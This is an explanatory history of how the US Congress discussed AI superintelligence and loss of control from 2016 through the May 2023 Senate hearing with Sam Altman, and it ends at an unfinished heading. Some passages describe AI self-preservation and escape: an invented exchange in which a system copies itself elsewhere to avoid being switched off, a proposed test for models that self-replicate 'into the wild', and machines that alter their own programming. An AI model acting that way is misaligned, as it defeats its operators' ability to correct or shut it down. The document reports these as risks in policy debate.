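# How the US Congress came to discuss superintelligence and loss of control of AI

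## How Congress discusses a technology, and the terms used

The United States Congress has discussed artificial intelligence (AI) in hearings, bills, closed meetings and public statements since at least 2016. Until 2022, members mostly asked what AI was and what it could do. From 2023, some also asked whether machines could surpass human intelligence, escape human control or cause a catastrophe. In 2026, a senator and a representative proposed banning "superintelligence".

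Between those two periods, on 30 November 2022, the company OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. The chatbot answered typed questions and requests in fluent prose on almost any subject, and its basic version was free.

Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives with 435 members and the Senate with 100. Both must pass a bill in identical form before it can become law (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024, in *CoCoHD*, a dataset of hearing transcripts). Committees do most of the detailed work, each within its own field, but most technologies, including AI, span several fields. *GovInfo Congressional Hearings*, from the data company AI Analytics, gives the example of a data-privacy bill, which would raise quite different questions in the Commerce, Judiciary and Intelligence committees.

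### How a hearing works

A hearing is a committee session, usually public, in which invited witnesses testify and members question them. The Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives* describes it as the main formal way in which committees gather information in the early stages of policy making. (The service is Congress's own nonpartisan research staff.)

The chair, who comes from the majority party, has the most say over a committee's hearings. In the House, the chair generally controls the schedule, sets the agenda and must give a week's public notice of the date, place and subject, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025, section on scheduling). Other majority members may recommend witnesses, but the chair decides on most of them, according to Ban, Park and You's *How Are Politicians Informed?*, a study of 74,082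 hearings held between 1960 and 2018. Committees usually try to hear a range of views, but a Senate committee may invite only people with a particular point of view, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026, section on arranging witnesses), which also notes that a celebrity witness can help to attract the press.

The ranking member, the senior member of the minority party on a committee, has to bargain with the majority for witnesses. Since 1971 House rules have entitled the minority to call witnesses on at least one day of a hearing, but minorities rarely invoke the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) describes it as a "backstop", because the majority normally agrees to invite witnesses the minority requests. The number depends on the committee. *Committee Hearings* (2011), a House Committee on Rules training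 sheet for members, mentions two arrangements, in which the minority gets either a third of the witnesses or one witness on each panel. On a panel of three or four people, either arrangement gives the minority one witness, so most of what a committee hears on a given day comes from people the majority wanted.

Witnesses file a written statement in advance, at least one day ahead in most Senate committees and often earlier, and then deliver a shortened version aloud. House rules also require witnesses from outside government to disclose federal grants or contracts and foreign-government payments related to the subject of the hearing, and to say whether they serve as a director or adviser, or in a similar position of trust, for an organisation with an interest in that subject. The list of required disclosures in the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern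 Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) does not include grants from private donors.

Members then ask questions, usually alternating between the parties, in order of seniority or arrival. House rules give each member five minutes with each witness, but according to an archived House guide, *House Rules Which Govern the Committee Hearing Process*, the five minutes usually cover the whole panel. The Senate has no chamber-wide limit, though several of its committees also hold members to five minutes. The chair decides whether to hold a second round, as Co-Equal's *Guide to Oversight Procedural Rules in the U.S. House of Representatives* (2023) explains, and members can send further questions in writing after the hearing. Because speaking time is scarce, the topics members choose are informative about their priorities. A member who spends two of five minutes on whether an AI system could resist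 being switched off has two fewer minutes for jobs, China or children's safety.

Ban and colleagues found that committees invite researchers and civil servants at higher rates when they are not considering a specific bill, and unions, trade associations and membership groups at higher rates when they are. An exploratory hearing on a new technology is therefore more likely to bring in academic vocabulary than a hearing on a bill. Congress has also had less technical expertise of its own since 1995, when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, a support agency that advised it on emerging technologies. Ban and colleagues found that the committees that had relied most on in-house information invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses after the closure, so outside experts did not make up for the loss.

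### What each kind of record shows

The published transcript is the fullest record of a hearing. It contains the opening statements, oral testimony, and questions and answers, followed by letters and written replies that arrived later. It also includes each witness's full prepared statement, even the passages the witness didn't read aloud. Transcripts average more than 33,000 words, and one can easily contain "superintelligence" a dozen times without any member having said it, which matters when counting mentions.

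Transcripts also appear late, and sometimes not at all. The Senate requires its committees to post a transcript or recording of each open hearing online within 21 business days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). A video satisfies that rule, and the printed version can take months or years to appear. Hiray and colleagues, who collected their material up to January 2024, found no transcripts for the House Energy and Commerce Committee in 2021 and 2022 and only a few for 2023. They attribute the gap to a preference for video during the pandemic. The gap covers the years just before and after ChatGPT's release, in a committee with wide responsibility for technology.

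A member's question is weaker evidence of the member's beliefs than it may seem, because committee staff often draft the questions. In the 2011 training sheet, the Republican majority advised its members to know the answers they wanted and to find out what the chair hoped to get on the record. It also suggested taking questions from interest groups or asking a friendly witness "what questions they want to be asked". The only risk it mentioned was that the other party might accuse the member of reading a lobbyist's script. So a question about human extinction shows that the member or the member's office thought the subject worth raising in public. The member may be worried, may want a witness to dismiss the worry, or may have taken the question from a staff memo. It is much stronger evidence of belief when a member returns to the subject in several hearings and then sponsors or cosponsors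 a bill on it.

Floor remarks are speeches in the House or Senate chamber. Members choose the subject freely and no witness is there to answer, so these speeches show members' priorities more directly than what they say in a hearing someone else called. The Congressional Record, the official daily account of proceedings, prints floor remarks along with statements that members submit without delivering them. It carries only brief notices of committee hearings. For example, an entry in the Congressional Record (2026) for 24 February gives the title of a hearing on electricity costs and records that the subcommittee heard "public witnesses", but does not name them or report their testimony.

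A letter to a company or an agency commits everyone who signs it to the same text, so it helps show which members agree with each other. But signing takes little effort, and the recipient may have no duty to reply. Press statements take even less effort. A member's office writes them for reporters and voters, and they are good evidence of how the member wants to appear on an issue.

Closed meetings are the hardest to use as evidence. A House committee can close a hearing only by a recorded vote and on limited grounds, such as a danger to national security. Informal briefings need no such vote and usually leave no public transcript, so outsiders depend on what participants later choose to tell the press. The participants who speak may not be typical of those who attended.

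Bills contain the most exact language, because their sponsors have to define what they want to regulate. But any member can introduce a bill without a vote, even if it has no realistic chance of passing. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced a bill to require developers of the most advanced AI systems to submit them for federal testing. The legislative tracker PolicySoup, in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), lists the bill as still before the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill is good evidence of what its two sponsors would like to enact, but no evidence that the Senate agrees with them.

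### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence, sometimes called artificial superintelligence or ASI, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not it is close to AGI or superintelligence.

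Members of Congress do not keep to these definitions. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, have proposed a ban on superintelligence. Their summary of the proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the word to systems whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or which someone could easily modify to that level. Most researchers would call that AGI. The summary also applies the word to any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, regardless of its general intelligence. Hawley and Blumenthal set the bar higher in their testing bill, where, according to the summary site CongressDocket, superintelligence involves long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. Sanders and Casar's proposal could therefore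 ban a system that would not count as superintelligent under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, whatever the cause. Examples include the deliberate release of a virus and the failure of a country's power grid. The term suits legislators because it allows for degrees of risk. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, weighs the anticipated benefits of a frontier model against its catastrophic risks, considering the probability and size of both.

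Existential risk is a narrower term for worse outcomes. Researchers generally use it for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which could include a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Congress's own legal definition covers only extinction. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, as The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024) quotes it, defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction". The U.S. Code dates the provision to 23 December 2022. That was a little over three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and before members of Congress began to talk much about human extinction in connection with chatbots. The Act is part of the annual defence act and instructs the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of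 global catastrophic risk.

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. In AI policy, the term usually refers to a proposal to stop the states from regulating AI. Race framing means presenting AI policy as a contest that the United States must win against China.

### Misuse and loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Members and reporters often confuse it with misuse, in which the system follows the instructions of someone who intends harm.

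An invented exchange shows the difference. A senator asks a witness from an AI company whether its model could help a terrorist make a virus. The witness says it might, so the company tries to train the model to refuse such requests. The senator then asks what could go wrong if nobody asks the model to do anything harmful. The witness answers that engineers with no harmful intent might give a system an ordinary task, find a fault and try to switch it off. The system might then copy itself to another computer because it could not finish the task once it was off.

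The terrorist's request is an example of misuse. The possible responses are familiar from other dangerous technologies, such as limits on who may use the model, screening of customers, and criminal penalties. These measures do little about the system that copies itself, because its operators are authorised and well-meaning. Preventing that depends on how developers train and test a system, and on whether they can still stop it when a test goes badly. The two problems can also combine, as when a criminal deliberately releases a system and then cannot regain control of it.

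The definition of an "adverse AI incident" in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, as published on the U.S. Congress website, lists "a loss-of-control scenario" separately from the risk of weaponization by a foreign adversary or a terrorist organisation. Members are seldom this precise when they speak. A member who complains that AI is "out of control" may be talking about companies that answer to no regulator, and one who demands "human control" may be talking about who decides when a weapon fires. Readers can tell only from the surrounding sentences whether the speaker means a runaway machine.

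By 2026 members were using all of these terms, and using some terms often. This could be because many members changed their minds, or because a few took up the subject, spoke about it repeatedly and invited witnesses who did the same.

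## 2016 to 2022: Congress asks what AI is

Well before ChatGPT, members of Congress talked about machines that might become smarter than people or escape human control. The chair of a House subcommittee raised the possibility in 2018, and one congressman had been warning about superhuman intelligence since 2003. But in the AI hearings of 2016 to 2022, members spent most of their time on jobs, research funding, biased data and competition with China, and witnesses generally treated human-level AI as distant.

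### The first hearing on AI

On 30 November 2016, six years before the release of ChatGPT, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, chaired a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". His office described it as the first congressional hearing to deal solely with AI in a press release, *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. The purpose was general education. In *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016), the Senate Commerce Committee promised an overview of the state of the technology, its policy implications and its effects on commerce.

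Cruz invited five witnesses. Greg Brockman was co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory. Eric Horvitz ran Microsoft's research lab, Andrew Moore was dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, and Steve Chien worked on autonomous spacecraft at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The fifth was the cancer geneticist Andrew Futreal, but the Computing Research Association's account, *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016), does not list him among those who appeared.

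Cruz's opening statement was mostly about economics. He cited a forecast that AI could double annual growth rates by 2035 and warned that losing the lead to China or Russia would have consequences for national security. Gary Peters of Michigan, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, talked about road safety. According to Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016), he said that human error causes 94 percent of the roughly 35,000 road deaths in the United States each year.

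When Cruz turned to the dangers of AI, he first asked the panel "does anyone know when Skynet goes online?", Route Fifty (2016) reported. Skynet is the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He also asked whether the entrepreneur Elon Musk was right to worry that AI developers might be "summoning the demon", according to CRA. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI officer on the panel, noted in his written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, that Musk was then co-chair of OpenAI.

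The witnesses played down the near-term danger. Horvitz replied that nothing like Skynet was close to possible with current technology. Moore called existing systems "idiot savants" that could search very well, but only within the space people had prescribed for them. Brockman thought general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away", according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness*, and preferred to work on questions that people could already answer. But the panel agreed that it was time to start thinking about long-term risks. Horvitz gave the example of how to stop systems from updating themselves or changing their own programming, which is a question about loss of control.

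The written testimony made general AI seem less distant. Brockman wrote that the field was "moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones". He was describing systems weaker than AGI, with several abilities, that could solve many tasks and improvise when they ran into trouble. He asked the government to measure their progress and to coordinate with industry on safety. He also cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research agenda whose first author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In *Testimony Submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation* (2016), Moore likewise suggested that deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress, might lead beyond narrow AI to general AI.

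Although the senators had asked about Skynet, the witnesses mainly requested money and people, especially funding for basic research. Moore described an "international war for talent" and said each computer science graduate with expert AI training added $5 million to $10 million to a company's bottom line. He suggested multi-year grants to keep the top 100 researchers in universities. Brockman asked Congress to maintain or increase the government's research spending, which was about $1.1 billion in 2015.

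### Narrow and general intelligence

The House took up general AI more directly on 26 June 2018, when two subcommittees of its Science Committee held a joint hearing. The Republican majority's staff wrote in the hearing's charter, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), that the purpose was to understand the state of the technology and "the difference between narrow and general intelligence". Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as recognising faces or preparing tax returns.

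Barbara Comstock, a Virginia Republican who chaired one of the subcommittees, explained the distinction in her opening statement by saying that a machine that excels at poker could not parallel park a car, whereas AGI would show intelligence across a range of tasks. She quoted Musk's view that AI was a fundamental risk to human civilisation and asked whether AGI might one day develop to the point where "we will lose control over machines of our own creation" (House Science Committee transcript, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). She was describing loss of control in the strict sense, more than four years before ChatGPT. She also called the idea "farfetched", put AGI decades away and said that her constituents had "less existential" concerns, such as privacy, cybersecurity and jobs.

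Daniel Lipinski of Illinois, the senior Democrat on Comstock's subcommittee, was less dismissive but just as willing to wait. In his *Opening Statement* (2018), he said that people saw AI as the stuff of dreams or nightmares, and feared that it could be both. He contrasted Hollywood's intelligent robots with "the real issues in AI", and spent most of his time on the federal role in research, the job market and the biased results that come from biased data. He put the questions raised in science fiction "a little further down the line", but said Congress would probably have to deal with them one day and needed to be ready.

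The witnesses disagreed about how soon general AI might arrive. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had led a study of AI based on expert opinion. He testified that general AI was unlikely to arrive fully "for decades if at all". Brockman, testifying again for OpenAI, was less relaxed than in 2016. He defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and said of the chance that it would arrive in the near term, "we can't confidently rule it out".

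Brockman based his argument on computing power. OpenAI had found that the amount used in the largest training runs, in which developers build a model from data, had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, for a total increase of 300,000-fold. Moore's law, the older rule of thumb for progress in computer chips, would have produced a 12-fold increase over the same period. OpenAI expected the growth to continue for five more years on existing hardware. Brockman argued that nobody could make confident forecasts while it lasted, though he didn't claim that it would be enough to produce AGI. He asked the government to start measuring progress in the field.

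He also said that machines might pursue goals their operators had specified badly, that malicious people might take over systems already in use, and that the economy might grow out of control for its own sake. The first two risks correspond closely to loss of control and misuse, so Congress had heard the distinction from a leading developer by the middle of 2018.

Lipinski noticed that the two witnesses differed and asked Brockman whether Persons's agency had missed something. Brockman repeated that the next five years were "a fog". Persons answered that many experts were mildly sceptical of rapid progress, because human intelligence is very hard to imitate and nobody has properly defined it. Lipinski, short of time, cut him off to ask how many jobs AI would replace. All three witnesses then discussed employment for the rest of Lipinski's time.

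Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, asked the panel how much the "doomsday-like comparisons" should concern people and what could make AI development more responsible. Persons warned against letting a science-fiction narrative set the agenda. Brockman said the situation was like trying to imagine the internet in the late 1950s, and that malicious use, unsafe design and bad choices about ownership and values were all real risks. Later in the hearing, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who also worked for Google, said her "doomsday scenario" would be to wake up in 20 years and find a lack of diversity among the people who build and lead the technology.

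Li's answer was closer to most members' concerns. Twelve members questioned the panel. Lipinski and Veasey asked about the prospect of general AI or a catastrophe, and Randy Weber, the Texas Republican who chaired the other subcommittee, asked Brockman to explain a phrase in his definition of AGI. Elizabeth Esty, a Connecticut Democrat, said general AI was the real issue for her but asked about diversity and ethics centres. Other members asked about schools, the electric grid, crime, espionage, universities and which countries were ahead. Weber asked for a yes or no answer on whether losing dominance in AI would put the United States in a bad position worldwide, and all three witnesses said yes.

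Two exchanges near the end suggest that Congress saw little need to act and doubted its own expertise. Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked whether AI required a new federal agency, and Brockman thought existing agencies could cope. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who had used neural networks in the 1990s, then asked whether anyone believed that Congress had enough technical expertise for issues like these. Weber replied, "I can answer that," apparently meaning that it did not.

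### Bias, jobs and national strategy

Members also began to write AI into bills. In December 2017 a bipartisan group led by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, introduced the FUTURE of AI Act, which would have set up a federal advisory committee on AI, as the law firm McLane Middleton explained in *America's First AI Legislation*. The bill defined AI very broadly, including systems that learn from experience, systems that perform tasks without much human oversight, and "systems that think like humans", according to an extract in Slashdot's *What Does Artificial Intelligence Actually Mean?*.

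The bill also separately defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a notional future system at least as advanced as a person across cognitive, emotional and social behaviour. The term was therefore in a Senate bill five years before ChatGPT, though the word "notional" shows that the sponsors regarded AGI as hypothetical. The bill placed no limits on building such a system, and it did not become law.

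Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through the annual defence act of August 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The act required the commission to study American competitiveness, foreign progress, military uses, the workforce and ethics. Its definition of AI included systems designed to think or act like a human, but the act did not mention general intelligence by name.

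On 26 June 2019, a year after Comstock's hearing, the House Science Committee held another on the societal and ethical implications of AI. Democrats had since won the House and now chose most of the witnesses. They included Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The worst system misclassified roughly a third of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, also testified, as did Jack Clark of OpenAI and Georgia Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The hearing dealt with bias, facial recognition, jobs and public funding for research.

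These subjects probably dominated because members could question companies and police forces about them right away. Buolamwini, for example, had measured errors in products already on sale. The case for worrying about AGI, by contrast, relied on extrapolation, and the experts who made it disagreed by decades about when AGI would arrive.

Legislation followed the same priorities. The *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (U.S. Code, 2020), which became law on 1 January 2021, coordinates federal research, and its first stated purpose is to "ensure continued United States leadership" in the field. In May 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, a Senate Armed Services subcommittee took testimony on a practical military matter, the use of AI in cyberspace operations (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Artificial Intelligence Applications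 to Operations in Cyberspace*, 2022).

### Brad Sherman's warnings

The exception was Brad Sherman, a Democratic representative from California, who had been worrying about superhuman machines since before most of his colleagues had reason to think about AI. He came to the subject through nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. On 9 April 2003 the House Science Committee held a hearing on a nanotechnology research bill, and the witnesses included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (House Science Committee, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, 2003).

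The following month, Sherman sponsored an amendment to have researchers study the implications of "nonhuman intelligence", according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House*. He also tried and failed to reserve 5 percent of the nanotechnology research budget for social and ethical questions.

A version of his concern became law in December 2003, when President George W. Bush signed the US Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*. The Act requires the national nanotechnology research programme to consider societal concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The provision calls only for research and public discussion, and it applies only to nanotechnology. Still, federal law referred to something like superintelligence 19 years before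 ChatGPT was released.

Sherman later set out his full argument in a speech, "Engineered Intelligence: Creating a Successor Species". His website dates the speech to 10 December 2007, but the text there, Sherman's *Engineered Intelligence* (2007), is a version he updated in October 2013, so some of its wording may date from after 2007. A nearly identical statement, Sherman's *Engineered Intelligence* (2019), has a firm date: he submitted it to the House Science Committee on 17 May 2019.

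Sherman called engineered intelligence, by which he meant both computers and genetically engineered brains, "more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons". He said the experts at the 2003 hearing had agreed that a computer would exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years, or about 2028. Intelligent computers would then help design more intelligent ones, in a feedback loop. Sherman rejected the reassurance that a computer is stuck in a box and cannot affect the world, saying that somebody would give it hands "in return for a good stock tip".

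He was a little reassured that intelligence and ambition are different things. By ambition he meant a survival instinct and a desire to change the world to ensure survival. He said that his washing machine did not seem to care whether he turned it off, but his pet mouse did, and that a very intelligent computer might be like the washing machine. He had therefore urged DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to build useful computers that avoided self-awareness, "or at least ambition". He thought society could have the benefits of supercomputers without creating a new level of intelligence, and could then pause and decide whether it wanted one.

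Self-improving machines, containment, resistance to being switched off and a deliberate pause later became familiar topics in congressional debates, but at the time they brought Sherman more ridicule than support. After he suggested that a committee look into supercomputers that might surpass people, the satirical blog Wonkette, in *Brad Sherman*, called the House Science Committee the "goofiest" in Congress. His argument hardly changed over 16 years, and the 2018 and 2019 hearings give little sign that it had persuaded his colleagues.

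Congress had therefore encountered the idea of losing control of AI before ChatGPT was released. Comstock had asked about it while chairing a hearing, the sponsors of the FUTURE of AI Act had defined AGI, and Brockman had described machines with badly specified goals. But the subject usually came up as a film reference or a matter for later decades, and Sherman was the only one of these members to make it a cause. From 2023, the idea seemed more urgent, and more members and witnesses were prepared to raise it as a problem for the current Congress.

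## January to September 2023: ChatGPT and the first hearings on extreme risk

Several members of Congress first used ChatGPT to show their colleagues what it could do. In January 2023 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, introduced a House resolution, written by ChatGPT, that urged Congress to focus on AI. The resolution would not have regulated anything, but it let Lieu show that a free program could draft legislation passably well.

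On 8 March a House Oversight subcommittee devoted its first hearing to AI. Gerald Connolly of Virginia, its senior Democrat, attributed the choice to members' interest in emerging technologies. The hearing's title included the question "Are We Ready for a Tech Revolution?" The House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI* (2023) lists four witnesses, one of them the minority's. The other three were Aleksander Mądry, a computing professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Scott Crowder of IBM; and Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the national security commission on AI and now led a non-profit group concerned with American competitiveness. *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2023) introduced AI as a matter for society, the economy and "ultimately national security".

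The Democrats' witness was Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group. She answered no to the question in the hearing's title. According to CAIDP, she told members that the country lacked the laws, public education and government expertise to manage such rapid change. Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the hearing, agreed in her closing remarks that the country was not ready for what would happen "in a short period of time". The majority's press release, the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2023), was more optimistic. It said Republicans had asked how to set guardrails without letting the government stifle innovation.

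The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held a hearing on the risks and opportunities of AI the same day. Interest was rising, but the March hearings still resembled those of earlier years. Human extinction became a subject of Senate hearings in May and July.

### The Senate questions Sam Altman

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified on 16 May before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Blumenthal chaired it and Hawley was the ranking member. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman had dined with dozens of lawmakers the evening before, and that several of them told the broadcaster CNBC his comments had impressed them. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of the technology behind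 chatbots.

Blumenthal opened the hearing with a recording of a voice that sounded like his own, warning of disinformation, discrimination and the exploitation of personal data. He then explained that software trained on his floor speeches had produced the voice, and that ChatGPT had written the words when he asked it how he would open the hearing (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He found the result impressive but worried about misuse, wondering what would have happened if the voice had endorsed a Ukrainian surrender or Vladimir Putin's leadership.

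Other senators had also experimented with AI. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had asked ChatGPT whether Congress should regulate AI and thought the answer balanced. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had asked it for a tweet about long queues at a polling place in Bloomington, and the tweet it produced directed voters to a made-up address. Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, said her staff had used AI to produce a convincing song in the style of her favourite band, BTS. These experiments showed members first-hand how AI could impersonate people and give false information, but members could not test the risk of AI escaping human control in the same way.

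Hawley asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and liberty, or like the atom bomb, whose consequences "continue to haunt us to this day". He said nobody in the room knew, because the answer depended on what Congress and the American people decided. His question was about how people would use AI, rather than what it might do on its own. Altman said that AI could be "a printing press moment".

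Early in the questioning, Blumenthal quoted an old warning by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest long-term nightmare, and asked what Altman's was.

Altman talked about jobs and did not mention that the sentence was about human survival. He expected GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model, to automate some jobs entirely, but he thought better jobs would replace them. He also asked the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Montgomery then described IBM's training programmes.

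Marcus first answered the question about jobs, saying that AGI would eventually replace a large share of human work but might be 50 years away. He then pointed out that Altman had never said what his worst fear was, and said he did not think it was unemployment. Blumenthal let Altman respond. Altman said he feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong", but he did not say how. Blumenthal then gave the floor to Hawley, who asked about elections.

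Senator Blumenthal read Altman, who was under oath, a warning Altman had written about the end of humanity, and the two then discussed employment. Blumenthal may have misunderstood the warning, or he may have preferred to discuss a danger that voters would recognise. No senator went on to ask Altman whether he still believed what he had written.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might regulate it badly anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use it, intentionally or not, "to kill all of us". He then asked each witness for two or three specific rules.

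Montgomery suggested more disclosure about data and performance, and a definition of the riskiest uses. Marcus wanted a safety review before any system reached 100 million people, an agency able to recall products, and funding for safety research. Altman proposed a licensing agency, safety standards and independent audits. One test he suggested was whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild". This was a test for loss of control, which went beyond Kennedy's scenario of people using AI to kill. Kennedy asked Altman to send him the details, and asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules.

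Late in the hearing, Marcus said that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risks". Altman thought it was appropriate to have spent most of the time on current risks, but said that more capable systems might not be very far away and that Congress should also discuss how to meet the challenges they would bring. Blumenthal agreed that the danger might be closer than many people realized.

Hawley then read out a list he had been keeping of possible harms from AI: lost jobs, invaded privacy, manipulated behaviour, manipulated opinions and degraded elections. He asked whether he had missed anything. The list did not include loss of control, mass death or weapons. He next asked whether the witnesses supported the six-month pause in development that an open letter had called for that spring.

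Marcus had signed the letter but said he agreed with its spirit more than its exact terms. He wanted to hold back the release of systems to huge numbers of people without outside review. Altman opposed a pause of fixed length. He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, and that safety standards mattered more than dates. (Hendrix's rush transcript prints Altman's reply under Hawley's name.) Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said nobody was going to pause, because "this thing is a race", and Blumenthal warned that foreign adversaries would carry on regardless.

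Of the thirteen senators who spoke that day, only Kennedy and Blumenthal mentioned a threat to everyone's life, and Blumenthal understood it as a point about jobs. Hirono discussed the harms that AGI might cause, but only after Altman brought up AGI in reply to her question about licences.

### Who should need a licence

Senators spent far more time on licensing, which would require companies to get the government's permission to build or release a powerful model. Altman had suggested it in his opening statement, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, took it up enthusiastically. He compared AI to nuclear power, where a federal commission must license a reactor before anyone can build it. He wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences. Altman and Marcus supported the idea of an agency.

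Montgomery told Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary. He said he could not understand how anyone could hold that view about perhaps the most transformative technology ever. IBM favoured what she called precision regulation, under which the government would regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring or elections, rather than the underlying technology, with stricter rules where the risk to people was greatest. Later, under questioning from Booker, she accepted that one could imagine a need for a specialised agency.

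Hirono saw a problem with IBM's approach, because the same model that writes a joke can help to commit election fraud. A regulator who waits to see how people use a model may have little to regulate until the harm occurs. But she found licensing hard to imagine too, given how many things the technology could do. Altman told her that he wanted licences for models approaching AGI, not for the models of 2023. He thought governments should take that technology as seriously as other very powerful ones. His main regulatory proposal was therefore meant for future systems that the senators had barely asked him about.

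Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman which AI models should require a licence. Altman said the easier option was to license models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, though that threshold would have to change as programmers found more efficient methods. The harder but more accurate option was to base the requirement on a list of dangerous abilities. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman named the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to help create new biological agents.

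The licensing scheme drew objections, some of them from the witnesses. Altman warned that the rules might slow American companies so much that China moved ahead, and that small firms might not be able to bear a burden that OpenAI could. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the companies it is supposed to supervise. He said a licensing system could look strict but do little except keep small competitors out. Blumenthal, who had spent much of his career in law enforcement, said Congress could create ten new agencies, but companies would "run circles around" them if they lacked money and scientific expertise.

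Hawley preferred lawsuits because he thought agencies usually ended up controlled by the industries they regulated. He proposed a federal right for anyone harmed by AI to sue the company responsible. Marcus replied that litigation could take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps, for example over mass-produced misinformation. Hawley answered that the threat of lawsuits alone would be powerful, and asked how IBM would like to face a claim for $100 billion. His remedy suits harms with an identifiable victim, such as injury from bad medical advice, but for a catastrophe it could work only as a deterrent, since courts can award damages only after the event.

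### The regret over social media

Senators of both parties explained their hurry by pointing to Congress's earlier failure on social media. Blumenthal said that Congress had faced the same choice then and "failed to seize that moment", and that predators and toxic content had harmed children as a result. At least eight senators compared AI with social media during the hearing.

Much of the regret concerned Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said the government had wanted to give a new industry breathing space, and that he was not sure he was happy with the outcome. Graham described a mother who complains three times to a company that its users are bullying her child. The company ignores her, the child dies by suicide and the law prevents the family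 from suing. He asked the witnesses whether they agreed that this must not happen again. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said Congress must not be as late with AI, because the consequences would be greater "by orders of magnitudes".

Altman agreed that companies should bear responsibility, and told Graham that Section 230 was not the right framework for his product. But he told Klobuchar that ChatGPT was "not social media", because one person uses it to produce text and can check or change the result. That text may then spread on social media, however.

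The comparison gave senators a reason to act before anyone could prove that AI had done great damage. It also led them back to familiar harms, such as addictive products, lost privacy, false news and the exploitation of children. Durbin was struck that large companies were asking for regulation, and he called the hearing historic. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) summarized Hawley's part in the hearing as concern about election integrity and company liability.

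### A House hearing about innovation

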